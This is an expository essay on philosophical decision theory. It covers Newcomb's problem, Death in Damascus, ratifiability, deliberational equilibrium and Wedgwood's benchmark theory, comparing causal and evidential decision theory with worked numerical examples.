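# Tournament Decision Theory and Its Rivals: How to Choose When Your Choice Has Been Predicted

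## The two standard theories and the predictions that trouble them

Abelard Podgorski's *Tournament Decision Theory* (*Noûs*, 2022) proposes a theory of rational choice that compares options two at a time, as in a round-robin tournament, and picks a winner from the overall results. Podgorski designed it for decisions in which your choice is evidence about facts that already affect how well that choice will turn out. The usual example involves a predictor who guessed your choice yesterday and arranged the outcomes based on that guess. The two standard theories of rational choice, causal decision theory and evidential decision theory, disagree about some of these decisions, and each gives answers that many people find wrong. Podgorski's theory is one of several attempted repairs, all of which respond to a small set of problem cases and two formulas.

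### Acts, states and credences

Decision theory takes a person's aims as given and works out how that person can best serve them without knowing everything that matters. A decision involves acts, which you choose between, and states, which are ways the world may be that your act does not influence. An act and a state together determine an outcome. In *On Dicing with Death*, Lu uses the example of an umbrella. The acts are taking it and leaving it, and the states can be rain and no rain. The four seasons can't be the states, because knowing that it is spring does not settle whether the umbrella would help you. A utility is a number that measures how much you want an outcome, and a credence is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly you believe that a state obtains.

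To score an act, you multiply the utility of its outcome in each state by a credence in that state, and add up the results. The two theories differ over which credence to use. Causal decision theory uses the credence you have now:

CEU(X) = Σ Pr(Sᵢ) × U(Sᵢ & X)

Here X is an act, the Sᵢ are the states, Pr(Sᵢ) is your present credence in a state, and U(Sᵢ & X) is the utility of doing X in that state. CEU stands for causal expected utility. Evidential decision theory uses your credence in each state given that you choose X:

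EEU(X) = Σ Pr(Sᵢ | X) × U(Sᵢ & X)

Pr(Sᵢ | X) is the probability you would assign to state Sᵢ if you added to your evidence that you choose X. Each theory recommends the act with the highest score.

Credence can shift in this way even when the act has no influence on the state. As Lu points out, rain is more likely given that you take an umbrella than it is overall, but umbrellas do not cause rain. Gallow (2020), in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, describes the same difference by separating facts your act could cause from facts it could not. Supposing that you will do something gives you information about both the good you are likely to bring about and the good you would have had anyway. Evidential decision theory counts both kinds of information, while causal decision theory counts only the first. This makes no practical difference in most ordinary decisions,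 where an act is usually good news because it is likely to do good.

### Newcomb's problem

A very reliable predictor has put two boxes in front of you. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. Yesterday the predictor guessed what you would do. If she guessed that you would take only the opaque box, she put the million in it; if she guessed that you would take both, she left it empty. Robert Nozick brought the puzzle into philosophy in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. In thousands of dollars, with utility equal to money, it looks like this:

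| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1000 | 0 |
| Take two boxes | 1001 | 1 |

The argument for taking both boxes starts from the fact that the opaque box is already either full or empty, and nothing you do now will change that. If it is full, taking both boxes gets you 1001 and taking one gets you 1000. If it is empty, taking both gets you 1 and taking one gets you nothing. One act *causally dominates* another when it has the better outcome in every state, so taking both boxes causally dominates taking one. The causal formula must give the same ranking. If p is your credence that the opaque box is full, the value of taking one box is 1000p, and the value of taking both is 1001p + 1(1 − p), or 1000p + 1. The difference is 1 for every value of p, so a causal decision theorist can choose without forming any view about p.

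The argument for taking one box treats your choice as evidence about what is in the opaque box. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice you make. Given that you take one box, your credence that the opaque box is full is 0.99, so the evidential score is 0.99 × 1000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990. Given that you take both, the score is 0.01 × 1001 + 0.99 × 1 = 11. The evidential theory therefore recommends taking one box.

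Even a predictor barely better than chance can produce the conflict. With these payoffs, taking one box has the higher evidential score once the predictor's reliability passes 50.05%. Gallow imagines a television game show whose producers predict contestants' choices by running their social media accounts through software that is right 51% of the time. The guaranteed prize is $10,000, and the evidential scores are $510,000 for leaving it behind and $500,000 for taking it. Spencer, in a review of the collection *Newcomb's Problem*, suggests that real cases might turn up in monetary policy, first-past-the-post elections and prisoner's dilemmas, where what you do may be evidence of what someone like you will do.

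Two-boxers complain that evidential decision theory recommends "managing the news", in David Lewis's phrase. Leaving the $1,000 behind gives you good news about the opaque box but doesn't change its contents. They also appeal to medical versions of the problem. Suppose that a gene causes both a taste for smoking and lung disease, and that smoking itself is harmless. Giving up smoking to avoid evidence of the gene looks plainly silly, and Podgorski takes intuition to be wholly on the causal side in such cases. Richard Jeffrey, whose book *The Logic of Decision* (1965) is a classic statement of the evidential theory, saw no effective difference between preferring an act and preferring to learn that you had performed it, since you make the news yourself. Arif Ahmed also defended the evidential theory in a 2014 book, and one-boxers generally point out that they end up richer.

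Some defenders of evidential decision theory still take both boxes. Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that you can feel which way you are leaning before you decide, a feeling the literature calls a tickle. The leaning is evidence about what the predictor guessed. Once you have taken it into account, your choice may give you no further evidence about the opaque box, and then the evidential theory also recommends taking both. Gallow grants that a tickle can do this but denies that it always will. You may not be able to tell what your inclinations are, or you may not know exactly how they will lead to a choice. Someone may also choose without reflecting at all, and the evidential theory would still rate taking one box above taking both. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) extends the discussion to the less stable problems below.

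Support for one-boxing and two-boxing varies by group. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports that in 2020, of the 1,071 philosophers who answered, 39% accepted or leaned toward two boxes, 31% accepted or leaned toward one, and 31% gave some other answer. Another 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. Among the 48 decision theorists who answered, 73% favored two boxes and 21% favored one, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a forum post that breaks the answers down by field. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* reports that in a 2009 survey of 931 philosophy faculty, 31% favored two boxes and 21% favored one, while undergraduates split about evenly. The 2009 and 2020 figures don't show a trend because they cover different groups of departments and count the undecided differently. The public seems to lean toward one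 box. When *Scientific American* invited its readers to send in their choice in 1974, 483 of the 652 who replied would have taken one box.

So Lu's claim that most philosophers think causal decision theory gets Newcomb's problem right is true of specialists but too strong for the profession as a whole. Specialists may agree because studying decision theory persuades people of the better argument, or because the people who go on to study it are those who already find the causal argument compelling. The surveys can't distinguish between these explanations.

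### The value of one act given another

Newcomb's problem becomes clearer with a piece of notation that most of the newer theories share in some form. Write V_X(Y) for the expected utility that act Y would have in the light of the evidence that you choose X:

V_X(Y) = Σ Pr(Sᵢ | X) × U(Sᵢ & Y)

This is the *conditional value* of Y given X. The credences come from supposing that you choose X, and the utilities come from doing Y. When X and Y are the same act, the formula is the evidential one, so V_X(X) is simply the evidential expected utility of X. With the 99% predictor, the four values in Newcomb's problem are these:

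| | Given that you take one box | Given that you take two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Value of taking one box | 990 | 10 |
| Value of taking two boxes | 991 | 11 |

Evidential decision theory compares the 990 at the top left with the 11 at the bottom right, which rest on different evidence. If you hold the evidence fixed by comparing values within either column, taking two boxes is worth 1 more. When the predictor is practically infallible, the values are 1000 and 1001 in the left column and 0 and 1 in the right, the same as the payoffs. The predictor almost never errs in the cases below, so their payoff tables can also serve as tables of conditional values.

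An act X is *ratifiable* when, given that you choose X, no other act has a higher conditional value, that is, when V_X(X) ≥ V_X(Y) for every alternative Y. Taking two boxes is ratifiable, but taking one box is not, because someone who has settled on one box has excellent reason to think that the million is there and therefore that taking both boxes would bring in 1001 (in thousands).

Conditional values also show where a troublesome quantity enters causal decision theory. Call your degree of belief, while you are still deciding, that you will choose a given act your *act credence* in it. Since your present credence in a state averages over what you might do, the causal score of an act averages its conditional values, with your act credences as the weights:

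CEU(Y) = Σ Pr(X) × V_X(Y), summing over the acts X

If b is your act credence in taking both boxes, taking one box scores 990(1 − b) + 10b, or 990 − 980b, and taking both scores 991 − 980b. The more you expect to take both, the less money you expect to find, but taking both always scores 1 more. Gallow plots the two scores for his own game show and gets parallel lines. Act credences can therefore change both scores in Newcomb's problem but never their ranking, and causal dominance is enough to guarantee this. Where no act dominates, the ranking may depend on how likely you think you are to choose each act.

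### Death in Damascus

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced a case in which no act is dominant. You learn that Death has an appointment with you tomorrow. He has already predicted whether you will be in Aleppo or Damascus, and he will wait for you in the city he predicted. He is practically never wrong. You live in Aleppo and can stay or go to Damascus, and survival is worth 1000 to you.

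| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Aleppo | 0 | 1000 |
| Go to Damascus | 1000 | 0 |

Staying and going are tied under evidential decision theory. Given that you stay, you will almost certainly meet Death in Aleppo, and given that you go, you will almost certainly meet him in Damascus, so each act scores 0. Podgorski finds this result dispiriting and intuitively right.

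What causal decision theory recommends depends on how likely you think you are to stay. Let a be your act credence in staying. Because Death predicts so well, a is also approximately your credence that he is in Aleppo. Staying then scores 1000(1 − a) and going scores 1000a. If you are 70% sure you will stay, staying scores 300 and going scores 700, so you ought to go. But as you prepare to leave, you become less confident that you will stay, and once that confidence falls below 50%, you ought to stay. Neither act is ratifiable, because each looks like a mistake if you suppose you have chosen it. A sufficiently reflective person who tries to follow the causal theory therefore can't settle on either act, and many philosophers think it irrational to go through with an act that looks wrong at the moment of decision.

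The instability remains when the predictor is less reliable. In Gallow's version, Death tends to guess Damascus, so he is right about 90% of the people who go there but only 60% of those who go to Aleppo. Let survival be worth 10 and let a be your probability that you will go to Aleppo. On the causal theory, Aleppo then scores 9 − 5a and Damascus scores 5a + 1, so the theory favours Aleppo when a is below 4/5 and Damascus when it is above. Again, becoming confident that you will go to either city makes the other the better choice. On the evidential theory, Aleppo scores 4 and Damascus scores 1.

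Getting a tie wrong is perhaps forgivable. In another version of the story, your friends and family are in Aleppo, and you would much rather die among them than alone after a hard ride through the desert. Podgorski assigns an extra 100 to being in Aleppo, whether you live or die.

| | He waits in Aleppo | He waits in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 100 | 1100 |
| Go | 1000 | 0 |

Most people who consider this case think you should stay. The evidential theory also recommends staying, which it scores at 100, against 0 for going. On the causal theory, if a is your act credence for staying, then staying scores 100a + 1100(1 − a), or 1100 − 1000a, and going scores 1000a. The scores are equal when a is 0.55. If you are 50% confident that you will stay, staying wins by 600 to 500. At 60%, staying scores 500 and going scores 600, so the causal theory recommends going into the desert because you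 think you will probably stay.

As before, both acts are unratifiable, but not equally so. If you stay, going would have been better by 900, and if you go, staying would have been better by 1100. You will therefore regret either choice, but you will regret staying less. Podgorski offers this as the common-sense explanation of why staying is right. Neither standard formula uses this comparison, because the causal score depends on how likely you think each choice is, and the evidential score leaves out what the other act would have brought.

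### A button and a coin

Andy Egan made this kind of objection in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2007), and the imbalance is much starker in his best-known example. Paul has a button that would kill every psychopath in the world. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but not nearly as much as he would hate to die. He is fairly confident that only a psychopath would press such a button. He doubts that he is a psychopath, partly because he doubts that he would press it.

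To see what goes wrong, suppose that leaving the button alone is worth 0, pressing it as a non-psychopath is worth 10, and pressing it as a psychopath is worth −90. If Paul's present credence that he is a psychopath is 5%, pressing has a causal score of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5, so the causal theory recommends it. But if that credence would rise to 95% given that he presses, the conditional value of pressing is −85. If it would be 2% given that he refrains, pressing would then look better than refraining by only 8. (These credences are consistent if Paul thinks there is about a 3% chance that he will press.) Neither act is ratifiable, but the regret from pressing, 85, is much greater than the regret from refraining, 8, and nearly everyone who hears the story tells Paul to leave the button alone.

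Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014) goes back to the symmetric case and adds a merchant. For a small fee he will toss a coin for you: heads you stay in Aleppo, tails you go to Damascus. Death can predict whether you will buy the toss, but he has no way to predict how the coin will land. With the fee at 1, as Podgorski sets it, the table needs four states, each pairing the city where Death waits with the way the coin lands:

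| | Aleppo, heads | Aleppo, tails | Damascus, heads | Damascus, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 1000 | 1000 |
| Go | 1000 | 1000 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy the coin toss | −1 | 999 | 999 | −1 |

Heads and tails can count as states even if you never buy the toss, Lu argues, because the merchant can flip his coin anyway. Lu also shows that splitting a state by an irrelevant fact leaves every causal score unchanged.

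The evidential theory recommends buying the coin. Staying and going are worth 0 each, as before, while the coin gives you an even chance of escape, so it is worth half of 999 plus half of −1, or 499. Causal decision theory never recommends buying it. Let q be your credence that Death is in Aleppo. One city scores 1000q and the other 1000(1 − q), while the coin scores 499 whatever q is. Since q and 1 − q can't both be below one half, at least one city always scores 500 or more. The same argument works for any fee above zero. Ahmed's diagnosis, as Podgorski reports it, is that you are better off playing high-stakes hide-and-seek against someone who can't predict where you are.

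Causal decision theorists have a better reply here than in the other cases. Lu argues that the case needs an explanation of how Death can predict nearly everything about you but not a coin toss, and that the intuition in favour of buying the coin becomes doubtful once this is explained. *Dicing with death*, a blog post by a self-described friend of causal decision theory, identifies a hidden assumption. Someone exactly undecided between two cities will still end up in one of them, and Ahmed has to assume that Death can predict which. If Death can't, staying undecided gives you the same even chance as the coin without the fee. The post concedes that on Ahmed's assumption the causal theory may permit no choice at all, and calls this "a little awkward".

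It also asks what happens when the fee is your arms. The evidential theory would still pay, provided that the loss of your arms is less than half as bad as death. But if you are confident that you will pay, you no longer have any reason to think that Death has anticipated the city you end up in, and walking straight to Aleppo gives you an even chance with your arms on. The point applies to the small fee as well, since buying the coin is unratifiable at any price: given that you buy it, at least one city is worth 500 or more against the coin's 499. What the post doesn't remove is the comparison between someone who walks to Aleppo and almost certainly dies, and someone who pays 1 and has an even chance of living. At a fee of 1 that comparison still seems to me—

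the traveller might say—reason enough to pay.

### Whether you can predict yourself while deciding

The causal calculations for Damascus all used a, your credence in your own act. Some philosophers hold that you have no such credence while you are making up your mind. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi are the best-known defenders of this thesis, often summarized as "deliberation crowds out prediction".

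Spohn argued in 1977 that decision theory depends on a division between acts, which you choose, and states, to which you assign credences, and that assigning credences to acts removes this division. Levi held that you can't treat a question as open to your own free choice and also forecast the answer. Both also appealed to a common account on which the odds at which you would bet on something measure your credence in it. But if someone offers you a bet on whether you will go to Damascus, you can make sure you win by going or staying, whichever you bet on, so the odds you accept reflect what you plan to do about the bet and no longer measure a belief. Huw Price added in 2007 that someone who is still deliberating can't have enough evidence to form a credence about what they will do.

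Alan Hájek argued against the thesis in 2016, with some justification. People seem to have opinions about what they will choose. Someone who has ordered the same dish on forty visits to a restaurant may seriously consider the menu and still expect to order that dish again. The argument from betting shows only that bets measure this belief poorly, and someone might hold the belief anyway.

James Joyce took a position between these in 2002. He allowed act credences during deliberation but denied that they should decide what you ought to do. Your choice is up to you, and making it gives you conclusive evidence about what you will do, whatever the earlier evidence suggested. Podgorski illustrates the point with a lazy traveller who knows that she will probably not bother to leave Aleppo. Her laziness gives her a reason to expect Death in Aleppo, which under simple causal decision theory is a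 reason for her to go to Damascus. That seems the wrong sort of reason, since she can prove the forecast wrong just by going.

If Levi and Spohn are right, causal decision theory has no answer in Death in Damascus, because your credence about where Death is commits you to a credence about where you will be, which they rule out. If Joyce is right, the theory has an answer but derives it from the wrong source. Even if Hájek is completely right, the awkward switch at 0.55 remains. The dispute doesn't affect Newcomb's problem, since dominance settles it without any credence about your own act.

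Evidential decision theory is less exposed to this problem, because its formula uses only credences in states given acts. Still, the textbook definition of those credences relies on credences in acts, since your credence in a state S given an act X is your credence in both together divided by your credence in X. Spohn suggested leaving the act credences unspecified and requiring only that some values for them be consistent with the conditional credences.

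### What a better theory has to do

Podgorski uses these cases to set demands for a new theory. It should recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, staying in Aleppo when Aleppo is the better place to die, and buying the coin when Death can't predict the toss. Its advice should not depend on your act credences, which are how likely you think you are to choose each act. He also wants it to avoid dilemmas, in which every available act is wrong. Simple causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes but fails the demands about Aleppo, the coin and act credences. Gallow also starts from the two-boxing verdict and wants a theory whose advice doesn't depend on act credences.

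The demands don't all have the same support. Someone persuaded by Lu will not insist that a theory recommend buying the coin. One-boxers reject the demand about Newcomb's problem, and they have much less to repair, since evidential decision theory already recommends staying in Aleppo and buying the coin, and gives act credences no weight of their own. Podgorski admits that judgments about Newcomb's problem "have always been a bit uncertain" and that the causal theory's problems might be enough to lead someone to accept the evidential one. The search for a replacement matters most to people who are sure that taking both boxes is right but can't accept that they should go to Damascus.

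## Ratifiability and deliberation to equilibrium

A causal theorist who can't accept the ride to Damascus may still hope to keep the causal formula and change only when you may act on its scores. The simplest change is to require that the act be ratifiable. Under a more ambitious one, your credences about which act you will choose change as you deliberate, and you wait until they stop changing before you act.

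### Jeffrey's rule

Richard Jeffrey introduced ratifiability in 1983, in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*. He had concluded from Newcomb's problem that the act with the highest evidential score is not always the right choice, and he wanted to correct his theory without bringing causal notions into it. His new rule excludes taking only one box, because it allows only ratifiable acts, which are those that score highest by the credences you expect to have once you have finally decided on them.

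Jeffrey described ratifiability informally. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, defines it precisely in terms of conditional values. Calculating those values requires a causal judgment about which states your acts don't influence. Anyone who has made that judgment can calculate causal expected utility directly, so the rule does little to help someone who hoped to avoid causal notions.

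Skyrms proves that ratifiability gives the causal theorist a guarantee. If you settle on an act that stays ratifiable up to the moment you choose it, and your credences in the states given each act never jump, then that act has the highest causal score at the moment of choice. This is because once you are certain of an act, your credences in the states are the same as your credences in the states given that act.

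The guarantee doesn't help in Death in Damascus, because neither act is ratifiable. Read strictly, Jeffrey's rule forbids both staying and going. *Tournament Decision Theory* also considers a relaxed version that permits every option when none is ratifiable. This avoids the dilemma but permits riding into the desert even when your friends and family are in Aleppo. When the merchant offers his coin, the strict rule forbids all three options, and the relaxed rule permits them all.

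The lack of a ratifiable act also limits what you can know about yourself. Skyrms shows that if you know you will choose an act with the highest causal score, and you know how you would break any tie, you can be sure in advance that your act will be ratifiable. But in a case he calls the Mean Demon, you lose 50 if a predictor correctly foresaw that you would choose the first act, 100 if he correctly foresaw the second, and nothing if he was wrong. Neither act is ratifiable, so you can't know both of these things about yourself. If you know only that you will choose an act with the highest score, your credences must be 2/3 in the first act and 1/3 in the second, where both score about −33. Skyrms thinks that someone who anticipates this problem may as well ignore ratifiability and choose the act that currently scores highest, despite the regret.

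### Three Shells

Jeffrey's rule can also go wrong when a ratifiable act exists. Skyrms made this objection in 1984 with a shell game that philosophers now call Three Shells. A reliable predictor has put money under three shells, and you may lift one. The columns show her prediction:

| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lift B | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Lift C | 0 | 10 | 9 |

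Given that you lift A, the other shells are almost certainly empty, so A is ratifiable. Given that you lift B, C is worth 1 more than B, and given that you lift C, B is worth 1 more than C, so neither is ratifiable. Under Jeffrey's rule, you should therefore lift A and collect 1, although people who lift B or C nearly always collect 9.

Schwarz's *Back to ratificationism?* gives a version with a larger gap. You may open a black box or a white box. If the predictor foresaw black, she put $2 in the black box and $1,000,000 in the white one. If she foresaw white, she put $1 in the white box and $1,000 in the black one. With only these two options, neither is ratifiable. Schwarz then adds a third option, opening neither box, which pays one cent. If the predictor foresaw this, she left both boxes empty. Opening neither box is now the only ratifiable act, though opening either one would almost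 certainly get you at least a dollar.

A two-boxer who makes this objection by comparing the 9 you expect from B with the 1 you expect from A uses different evidence for each act, as the one-boxer does in comparing 990 with 11. But the case against A doesn't need that comparison. A ranks last by the causal formula unless you are already at least 90% sure that you will lift it. At 50%, for example, A scores 0.5 and each of the other shells scores at least 4.5. Taking both boxes, by contrast, scores highest whatever you expect to do.

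### Letting your credences move

Skyrms's own remedy was to model how a person's credences change during deliberation. Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce built theories of rational choice on that model, which Podgorski groups together as deliberational causal decision theory. The procedure has four steps:

1. Calculate the causal score of each act from your present credences.
2. Raise your act credence in acts that score above your average expectation, and lower it in acts that score below.
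3. Update your credences in the states to match, and calculate the scores again.
4. Repeat until no further change is called for.

Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives one possible rule for the second step. Average the scores of the acts, with your act credences as the weights, and call the result the status quo. Then multiply your credence in each act by its own score divided by the status quo:

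new Pr(X) = Pr(X) × CEU(X) / Σ Pr(Y) × CEU(Y)

The rule requires positive scores. In the version of Death in Damascus where you would rather die in Aleppo, staying scores 1100 − 1000a and going scores 1000a, where a is your act credence in staying. A traveller who begins 70% sure of staying goes through these stages:

| Round | Credence in staying | Score for staying | Score for going | Status quo |
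|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.700 | 400 | 700 | 490 |
| 1 | 0.571 | 529 | 571 | 547 |
| 2 | 0.552 | 548 | 552 | 550 |
| 3 | 0.550 | 550 | 550 | 550 |

At the start, going scores higher, so she becomes less confident that she will stay. That makes Death less likely to be in Aleppo and raises the score for staying. A traveller who begins at 0.4 approaches the same point from the other side, moving to 0.538 and then 0.549. At 0.55 the scores are equal and nothing moves. (Under this rule, someone completely certain of one act never moves either, because multiplying a credence of zero leaves it at zero.)

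Deliberation stops when the traveller's credence in staying is 0.55. At that point the two regrets, 900 for staying and 1100 for going, are equal once each is weighted by her credence in the act that would bring it, since 0.55 × 900 and 0.45 × 1100 are both 495. She therefore ends up leaning slightly toward the act she would regret less.

Schwarz likes the model but wonders why discovering that an act scores higher should make you more confident that you will do it. Joyce answers that the discovery strengthens your motive to do it, and that your motives are some guide to what you will do. He also says that describing deliberation as a process is only an aid to understanding, and that the equilibrium is what matters.

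### What you may do at equilibrium

Joyce holds that people misread causal decision theory when they take it to require whatever act scores highest at the start. On his reading, you should evaluate the acts by your present credences, but act on that evaluation only once it meets two conditions. It must use all your available evidence about what the acts would cause, including evidence about which way you are leaning. It must also be consistent with your being confident that you will do whatever it ranks highest. The traveller who is 70% sure she will stay has an evaluation that fails the second condition, since going looks better to her only because she thinks she probably won't go.

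At equilibrium both conditions hold, and Joyce thinks you may then rationally do any act to which you still give some credence. The acts score the same, so you pick one without judging it better than the others. He also reinterprets the act credences, which were predictions during deliberation, as measures at equilibrium of how strongly you are motivated toward each act. A traveller whose credence in going to Aleppo is 0.55 leans toward Aleppo but can still rationally ride to Damascus.

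For Arntzenius, deliberation ends in a mixed decision, a division of credence between the acts. His theory doesn't then endorse picking either city. He is also much less willing than Joyce to accept regret. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) borrows a maxim from Édith Piaf's song "Non, je ne regrette rien": a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. He develops the maxim into the principle of Desire Reflection. In the weak form that Joyce gives, how much you want an act now should equal your expectation of how much you will want it after learning more.

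Arntzenius argues that evidential decision theory violates the principle and that standard causal decision theory doesn't. In Newcomb's problem with the 99% predictor, someone who uses evidential scores now prefers taking one box by 979. Yet she knows she would prefer taking both by 1 if she looked inside the opaque box, whether it was full or empty. Causal scores have no such mismatch, because they are already averages over what you might learn. In Damascus, a traveller at equilibrium assigns staying a score of 550. Staying will be worth 100 if she learns that she stays and 1100 if she learns that she goes, and 550 is the average of these values, weighted by her probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45.

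So Desire Reflection holds in Damascus even though the traveller will regret whichever city she ends up in. The maxim is stricter than Desire Reflection. She has no reason to prefer either city while her credence is split, but she does as soon as she finds herself on the road.

Joyce accepts the regret and rejects the strong rule that you can't rationally choose an act you know you will regret, because when no act is ratifiable you will regret every one. A weaker rule forbids an act you will regret if you have an alternative you wouldn't regret. That rule causes no problem in Damascus, but it fails in Three Shells because it would require you to take the shell with 1 under it, the only act you wouldn't regret.

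Plommer (2015) argues in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* that Arntzenius's proposal yields incorrect expected utilities in many of the cases it was meant to solve, and tentatively defends Joyce's alternative.

### Where the equilibrium falls short

The traveller asked which city to be in, and the theory gives her a credence of 0.55. Podgorski objects in *Tournament Decision Theory* that this replaces a practical question with one about belief. We also can't read the answer as an instruction to randomize, since she may be unable to randomize or may be penalized for it. One reply is to adopt David Velleman's view that a decision is a kind of belief about what you will do, a belief that makes itself true. A split credence could then count as a kind of decision, but only for someone who accepts that view. Joyce's idea of picking lets the traveller act without accepting Velleman's view, but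 it leaves her free to go to either city, as the relaxed version of Jeffrey's rule already did.

That freedom is the main problem in the version where Aleppo is the better place to die. Most people think she should stay, but the theory assigns both cities a value of 550. Joyce replies that we shouldn't expect more from decision theory than a stronger leaning toward the better-supported act. His most detailed defence of this reply uses another of Egan's cases, Murder Lesion.

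You have a gun aimed at the wicked King Alfred. Killing him is worth 10, missing him is worth −10 because he will have you tortured, and refraining is worth 0. Thirty percent of people in your position have a brain lesion that makes their hands tremble, so they would miss. Seventy percent of those with the lesion shoot, while only 10% of those without it do, and they never miss. Shooting starts with a causal score of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, but neither act is ratifiable. Given that you shoot, the probability of the lesion is 75%, which lowers the value of shooting to −5. Given that you refrain, the probability is 12.5%, and shooting would have been worth 7.5.

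Egan thinks that you should refrain and that causal decision theory wrongly tells you to shoot. Joyce denies both claims. He argues that favouring shooting is evidence that you have the lesion, and that you should keep updating on that evidence until your credence in the lesion is 50% and both acts score 0. You may then do either, but he says you will lean toward refraining, with a credence of only 0.4 that you will shoot.

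This leaning depends on how you update. Joyce gets an equilibrium credence in shooting of 0.4 by holding fixed the rates at which people with and without the lesion shoot. If you instead hold fixed the probability of the lesion given each act, the equilibrium credence is 0.6, and you lean the other way. Joyce prefers the first method but admits that he has no principled argument against the second. This weakens his reply, because the leaning is all that the theory preserves of Egan's verdict, and its direction depends on which method you use.

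The coin creates a different difficulty in Dicing with Death. The traveller without ties to Aleppo reaches equilibrium when she thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city. Staying and going then score 500 each, and buying the coin scores 499. As long as she has any credence in going to a city without the coin, 499 is below the status quo, so each further round of deliberation lowers her credence in buying. She ends up undecided between the cities and never buys the coin. On Ahmed's assumption that Death can predict where an undecided person will go, she will almost certainly die.

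Your initial credences about what you will do can also matter more than the theory's defenders would like. Skyrms describes a Nice Demon who gives you 1 if you do the first act as he predicted, 2 if you do the second as he predicted, and nothing if his prediction was wrong. Skyrms uses the case to show that evidential and causal scores need not come to agree as deliberation ends, but it also shows that your initial credences can determine which of several equilibria you reach. If p is your credence that you will do the first act, that act scores p and the second scores 2(1 − p). If you begin with p at 0.9, as in Skyrms's example, the scores are 0.9 and 0.2, so deliberation makes you still more confident of the first act and you get 1. If you begin with p below 2/3, you end up doing the second act and get 2.

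Deliberational theory has the same weakness in Three Shells. If you begin almost certain that you will choose A, deliberation makes you certain of it, but if you begin with equal credence in each shell, you end up undecided between B and C. Schwarz grants that beginning nearly certain of the poor option is implausible, but says that in other cases even starting out indifferent leads to the worse equilibrium. Deliberational theory stops your initial act credence from determining the result in Damascus, where every undecided traveller reaches 0.55, but not in general.

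### Can the causal verdicts stand?

Some causal theorists deny that these cases call for a repair. Timothy Luke Williamson defends the causal verdicts in *Causal Decision Theory Is Safe from Psychopaths* (2021), whose title refers to Egan's button. *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory* argues more narrowly that Egan judges the button case under a description inconsistent with the one causal decision theory evaluates. But it concedes that the theory can recommend unratifiable acts and that this is a problem for how intentions develop.

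Schwarz's example of the black and white boxes gives causal theorists a stronger argument. If you choose the black box, you should expect it to contain $2 and the white box to contain a million dollars. If you choose the white box, you should expect it to contain $1 and the black box to contain $1,000. Evidential theory recommends the black box, since $2 is more than $1. But if you were about to open it, a friend who had looked inside both boxes would tell you to switch. Schwarz thinks that opening the black box is as irrational as taking one box in Newcomb's problem. He thinks that opening the white box is irrational too, since you would then expect more money in the black one. He concludes that a rational person should remain undecided.

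Someone who already takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem should take this argument seriously. The imagined friend is a good reason to distrust the evidential score, even when that score gives the intuitive answer. But in Damascus, a friend who had read Death's appointment book would object to either choice, and following the friend's advice would be worth 900 to someone settled on staying and 1100 to someone settled on going. The argument gives no reason to ignore that difference, and it doesn't support the advice that someone 60% sure of staying should leave.

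Schwarz then suggests that your real options are states of decision and indecision, so you can choose to remain undecided. Jeffrey's rule then has an answer in the two-box case, because indecision is ratifiable. When you may also open neither box, opening neither and remaining undecided are both ratifiable, and you can choose indecision because it has the higher evidential score. This removes both Skyrms's objection and the dependence on a starting point. But Schwarz isn't sure that it works, because someone might punish indecision, or you might dislike leaving things open.

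Ordinary randomizing is not a substitute. Joyce points out that if a random device decides whether you shoot the king, independently of the lesion, the causal score of using it lies between the scores of shooting and refraining. If those scores differ, one of the two acts will score higher than using the device.

### Stable access

In *Why Take Both Boxes?* (2019), Jack Spencer and Ian Wells offer a diagnosis of what goes wrong. They hold that a quantity can guide your choice only if you have stable access to it. This means that you can tell which act has the most of that quantity, and that you can still tell this as you settle on choosing that act.

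Causal expected utility fails this test in Damascus. Going scores higher when you are 70% sure that you will stay, but staying scores higher, by 1000 to 100, once you are 90% sure that you will go. But in Newcomb's problem, you can tell that taking both boxes will get you more money than taking one, and nothing you learn about your own choice changes this. Spencer and Wells therefore think that two-boxers can appeal to the actual payoffs and don't need a general rule about causal expected utility or dominance.

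Waiting for equilibrium doesn't give the traveller stable access. Her scores remain at 550 each only while her credence remains at 0.55, and once she decides to stay, they become 100 and 1000. Joyce would resist this use of her choice as evidence. He argues that when a state is merely correlated with how you pick between equally good acts, learning how you will pick is irrelevant to what you should do. That is hard to accept in the Damascus case, where you can work out where Death is waiting once you learn which city you will pick.

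## Wedgwood's benchmark theory

The philosopher Ralph Wedgwood counts that kind of evidence from the start. In *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem* (2013), he weights each state by your credence in it given the act, as evidential decision theory does. But he scores an act in each state only by how well it does compared with the other acts in that state. Briggs, who responded to the proposal before Wedgwood published it, named it benchmark theory in *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes* (2010).

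### Gandalf's advice

In *The Lord of the Rings*, Frodo wishes that Sauron had not returned in his lifetime, and Gandalf answers that people can only decide what to do with the time they have. Wedgwood takes that "time" to be the state you are actually in. Some states are much better than others, but you can't affect which one you are in, so how good a state is overall gives you no reason to choose any particular act. All that matters is how much better or worse each act is than the others in that state.

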